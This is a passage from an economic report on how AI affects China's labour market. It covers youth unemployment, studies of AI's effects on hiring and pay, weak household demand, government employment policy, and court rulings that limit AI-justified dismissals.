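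The central government still wants far more computing power. The planning agency cites an estimate of 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, and the state-owned Bank of China has promised at least 300 billion yuan of financing, according to *智算中心“满载”与“闲置”并存* (Securities Times, 2026). The newspaper says that new projects now need customers' orders before approval and professional operators afterwards. This should prevent some of the worst waste if the orders come from companies that need the computing power, but a city could meet the rule by asking a company it owns to place an order.

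## Labour data: worker shortage, job loss and household spending

AI may eventually make up for much of the output China loses as its workforce shrinks. But China now has too few jobs for its young people, and recent studies suggest AI is making entry-level office jobs harder to find. The new industries also employ far fewer people than construction and property do, so households may not earn enough from the AI boom to buy what it produces.

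### A shrinking workforce with too few jobs

By the rough estimate given earlier, the shrinking workforce lowers annual growth by about 0.4 percentage points. In most forecasts AI adds 0.2 to 0.8 points, so it could plausibly offset a large part of the loss in national output.

It is less clear that China needs this help yet. In October 2026, urban unemployment was 17.2% among people aged 16 to 24, 7.3% among those aged 25 to 29, and 3.9% among those aged 30 to 59 (钛媒体, *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据*, 2026). The youth rate had reached 18.9% in August, matching the highest since the statistics bureau adopted its current method (Cheng, *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*, 2026).

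The bureau attributes the summer rise in youth unemployment to graduates looking for their first jobs, and the rate fell in September, according to 中新网's *国家统计局公布9月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). But the rate is usually lowest in June, and this year's June rate of 14.9% was the highest for that month under the current method. *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026) adds that a record 12.7 million students were due to graduate this year. Zhaopeng Xing, an economist at ANZ, blames weak demand and the adoption of AI at work. AI cannot be the original cause, because youth unemployment passed 20% in 2023, before many Chinese companies used language models, although the measure used then included students.

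National figures show no sign of mass job losses. Urban unemployment averaged 5.2% in the first ten months of 2026, the same as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026).

Some employers still cannot find the people they want. 环球网 reports 3.5 openings for every AI specialist and 5.2 for every robotics specialist. Such shortages can exist alongside unemployment. Suppose a city has 1,000 vacancies for robot technicians and care workers, and 3,000 unemployed graduates who studied accounting or translation. The city lacks workers in two occupations even though it has 2,000 more job seekers than vacancies. If AI then replaces 500 bookkeepers, the vacancies remain and the number of unemployed people rises to 3,500. Retraining could fill the vacancies, but 2,500 people would still have no work.

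The boom in AI hiring doesn't help most of these graduates. AI job postings on the recruitment site Maimai rose 8.7-fold in the first four months of 2026 (China Daily, 2026), but Caixin Global's *China’s AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026) notes that people without technical training find these jobs hard to enter.

Software that replaces office workers in the late 2020s would do so when graduates are plentiful, and it would do little to ease the likely shortages of workers on farms and in care homes.

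### Jobs in old and new industries

Construction and property employed 87 million people in 2023, or 12% of all workers, up from 72 million in 2018, according to national economic census figures cited by Tian and colleagues. The total rose even though the property slump had begun by 2023, perhaps because builders were still finishing homes they had sold earlier. Tian and colleagues expect that job losses since 2023 have been large, but they infer this from the fall in building.

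Tian and colleagues also compared listed companies in an old industry, cement, and a new one, chips. The median chip company had 830 employees and the median cement company 20,174, while average pay was three times as high at the chip companies. On those figures, the cement company's total payroll is about eight times the chip company's.

This comparison partly reflects the size of listed cement companies, so jobs per million yuan of sales would be a fairer measure. *10月失业率降到5.1%，就业大局稳住了* (张, 2026) reports that, in input-output models, high-tech industries create less labour income and fewer jobs than property or services, but it gives no numbers.

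The AI industry is unlikely to absorb many displaced builders. China has about 6,200 AI companies. If each employed 830 people, they would employ 5.1 million, about 6% of the number in construction and property. Most probably employ fewer, though a few are much larger. Labelling data for AI models takes less training than designing chips, but the seven national data-labelling bases had only 85,000 workers in September 2025. Companies that use AI will have a larger effect on employment.

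### What AI has done to hiring and pay

The most encouraging Chinese study uses data from before ChatGPT's release. Hu Lianyi and colleagues combined online job advertisements with patents, and separated the tasks AI could replace from those it could assist and those it created. They calculate that AI added a net 1.137 million posts between 2016 and 2021, or 2.6% of the new posts on the recruitment platform. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi of Peking University (2026) describe this and many of the studies below in a review, *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*.

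Results for language models are less favourable. Zhang Dandan and colleagues at Peking University used about 1.25 million advertisements from the recruitment site Zhaopin to score how much of each occupation's work a language model could do. Li (2025) reported in China Daily that the university and Zhaopin then found larger falls in job postings between 2022 and 2024 for occupations with higher scores. Editing and translation scored 0.89, and a group that includes administration, finance and legal work scored 0.68.

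That correlation could have other causes. The economy was weak in those years, and a finance company that was losing business would have hired fewer analysts with or without AI. Also, the score measures what a model could do, and a company may still leave that work to people.

Newer data suggest that the pressure falls mainly on junior staff. ShanghaiTech University built a database from 743 million recruitment records covering 2022 to April 2026 (Yicai Global's *China's Labor Market in AI Era*). Its researchers conclude that jobs asking for one to three years' experience are under pressure, but they do not expect a general unemployment crisis (Yicai Global's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market, but Job Disappearance Is False Proposition*). Zhang reaches a similar view in Caixin Global's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026). This would fit the stable unemployment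 rate among people over 30, since a company that stops recruiting juniors can keep all its existing staff.

Studies link AI to higher pay for some workers, but also to more work that is often less secure. Mo Yiqing and colleagues studied 73 million job advertisements from 2014 to 2024 and found that jobs requiring AI skills paid about 8% more on average. Li Lixing and Mo found that women's pay rose by about 12% relative to men's when an occupation's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher. Liu Xing and colleagues found that the same increase in exposure raised the share of flexible jobs in companies' labour demand by 1.13 percentage points. Such jobs usually offer less security than full-time posts.

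The most alarming estimate is that ChatGPT lowered daily pay by 19.9% in the freelance jobs most exposed to it, such as translation, writing and programming. Zhang Yi and Jiang Shan based this estimate on more than five million online advertisements for part-time work from July 2022 to June 2023. They attribute the fall to weaker demand from employers, since they found no surge in the number of people seeking this work.

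There are good reasons to doubt the size of that estimate. ChatGPT appeared about a week before China abandoned most of its Covid restrictions, and lifting them also changed the demand for online work. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and Chinese companies had few good alternatives before the study's data end. Freelancers could still have lost foreign customers or faced competitors who used ChatGPT unofficially, but a 20% effect within seven months seems very fast.

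Nearly all these studies also rely on job advertisements, which record the jobs companies say they want to fill but not how many people they employ or what they actually pay them. Li and Wang want researchers to combine advertisements with employment records and evidence of actual AI use. American researchers using payroll data have found employment falling among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, which makes the Chinese findings on junior staff more believable.

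### Whether households can buy what companies produce

Suppose a town has one company with 100 workers. Each earns 100 yuan a day and makes one product a day, households spend everything they earn, and the company has no other costs. AI then lets 90 workers make 100 products.

| | Before AI | AI, same price | AI, lower price | AI, lower price and new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in work | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
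| Household income, yuan a day | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Price of a product, yuan | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Products sold | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Spending on care services, yuan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

If the price stays the same, the company has ten unsold products and will soon dismiss more people. If it cuts the price by 10%, it sells everything, but the town produces no more than before and ten people are out of work. The economy grows only when those ten find other work, in this case looking after the elderly. The town then has the same 100 products plus 1,000 yuan worth of care.

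This is the main objection to relying on AI for growth in a country where demand is already weak. Fu Linghui, a spokesperson for the statistics bureau, said in November that the imbalance between strong supply and weak demand was fairly pronounced, according to 经济日报's *10月份主要指标显示——经济运行总体平稳向新向优* (2026). Retail sales of goods and services grew only 2.5% in the first ten months of 2026. But consumer prices rose 0.7% in the year to October, so China as a whole does not fit the falling-price column. The property slump explains weak spending much better than AI does, and so far AI has probably added to demand through data centres and exports.

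Optimists expect cheaper goods to leave people with more money for other things. Li and Wang note that as people become richer, they tend to spend more on health care, education and entertainment, which all need a lot of workers. When AI makes some tasks cheaper, the tasks that still need people become relatively scarce, which can support the pay of the workers who do them. Chinese spending on services is already growing faster than spending on goods, with retail sales of services up 4.9% in the first ten months.

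How well this works depends on whether displaced workers can and will take the new jobs, and on whether households spend the money they save when goods get cheaper. Many Chinese families put money aside for illness and old age. The IMF therefore recommends more support for consumption, including stronger social protection, and less support for favoured industries. Moving 1% of GDP from industrial subsidies to households would give each person about 1,000 yuan a year.

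Tian and colleagues expect little redistribution from the new industries because China relies heavily on value-added tax, which rich and poor households alike pay when they spend. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, the government would need other ways to collect and share the gains.

Economists have begun to model policy responses. In a simulation by Chen Binkai and colleagues, AI makes the Chinese economy grow faster, but not by enough to make up for greater inequality. They find that redistribution and subsidies for AI that assists workers could reduce the damage. Sun Haoning and colleagues find that taxing AI services and paying the revenue to households works better than restricting automation or subsidising employment. These results depend on assumptions about how many jobs AI replaces, and the hiring studies have not established that number.

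### What the government is doing about jobs

The employment clause in the AI Plus Opinions of August 2025 was short, and officials have since expanded on it. In January 2026 the labour ministry said it was drafting a document on AI and jobs (Li, 2026, *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*). In June the State Council published a five-year employment plan that promotes AI-related jobs but gives priority to stable employment in labour-intensive industries (Huang, *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*). In July the labour ministry and three other agencies called for a system to assess how AI affects employment.

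The State Council's General Office (2026) issued the most detailed document, its own Opinions on AI and employment, in October. It wants companies to use AI first in dangerous jobs and those with too few workers, and officials to be cautious about how widely and quickly AI is adopted in labour-intensive industries. It encourages companies to warn affected workers in advance and help them find other work. Some AI projects that could eliminate many jobs will need an employment risk assessment before approval, and officials must include AI in their plans for dealing with mass unemployment.

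This advice conflicts with the AI Plus penetration target for 2027, and the October document sets no numerical jobs target to balance it. The document's section on income is weaker still. It calls for companies to design suitable pay for AI staff and reward highly skilled people, which could widen pay gaps, and it has no plan for transferring AI profits to households. Its most concrete help for people outside regular employment is a promise to extend social insurance to more flexible workers.

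The General Office also ordered a survey of where companies use AI, which jobs it creates or replaces, and which skills employers want. If the statistics bureau or the labour ministry publishes the results, they could be much more useful than counts of job advertisements.

### Court rulings on dismissal

Chinese courts and arbitrators have given some protection to people who already have jobs. In April 2026 a Hangzhou court published its ruling in the case of Zhou, a quality assurance supervisor who earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of AI models. When AI took over his work, his employer offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him after he refused, according to *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

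China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a merger or relocation. The court ruled that replacing Zhou with AI did not qualify, that the company had not shown the contract was impossible to perform, and that the pay cut made its alternative offer unreasonable. A Beijing arbitration panel had reasoned similarly in the case of a map data collector, finding that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and could not pass the risk to its employee.

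The headline of Swezey (2026), *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds*, somewhat overstates the ruling, which means that AI does not automatically justify a dismissal. A company can still negotiate a departure or offer a reasonable new post. The cost of losing is also modest. Zhou's employer had to pay more than 260,000 yuan (Jungco, 2026, *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*), which is between ten and eleven months of his old salary. If AI can do his job at little cost, the company recovers that money in less than a year.

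The rulings also don't help graduates who are never hired. They may even make it slightly harder for graduates to get hired, because a company that expects to automate a job soon has another reason not to fill it.
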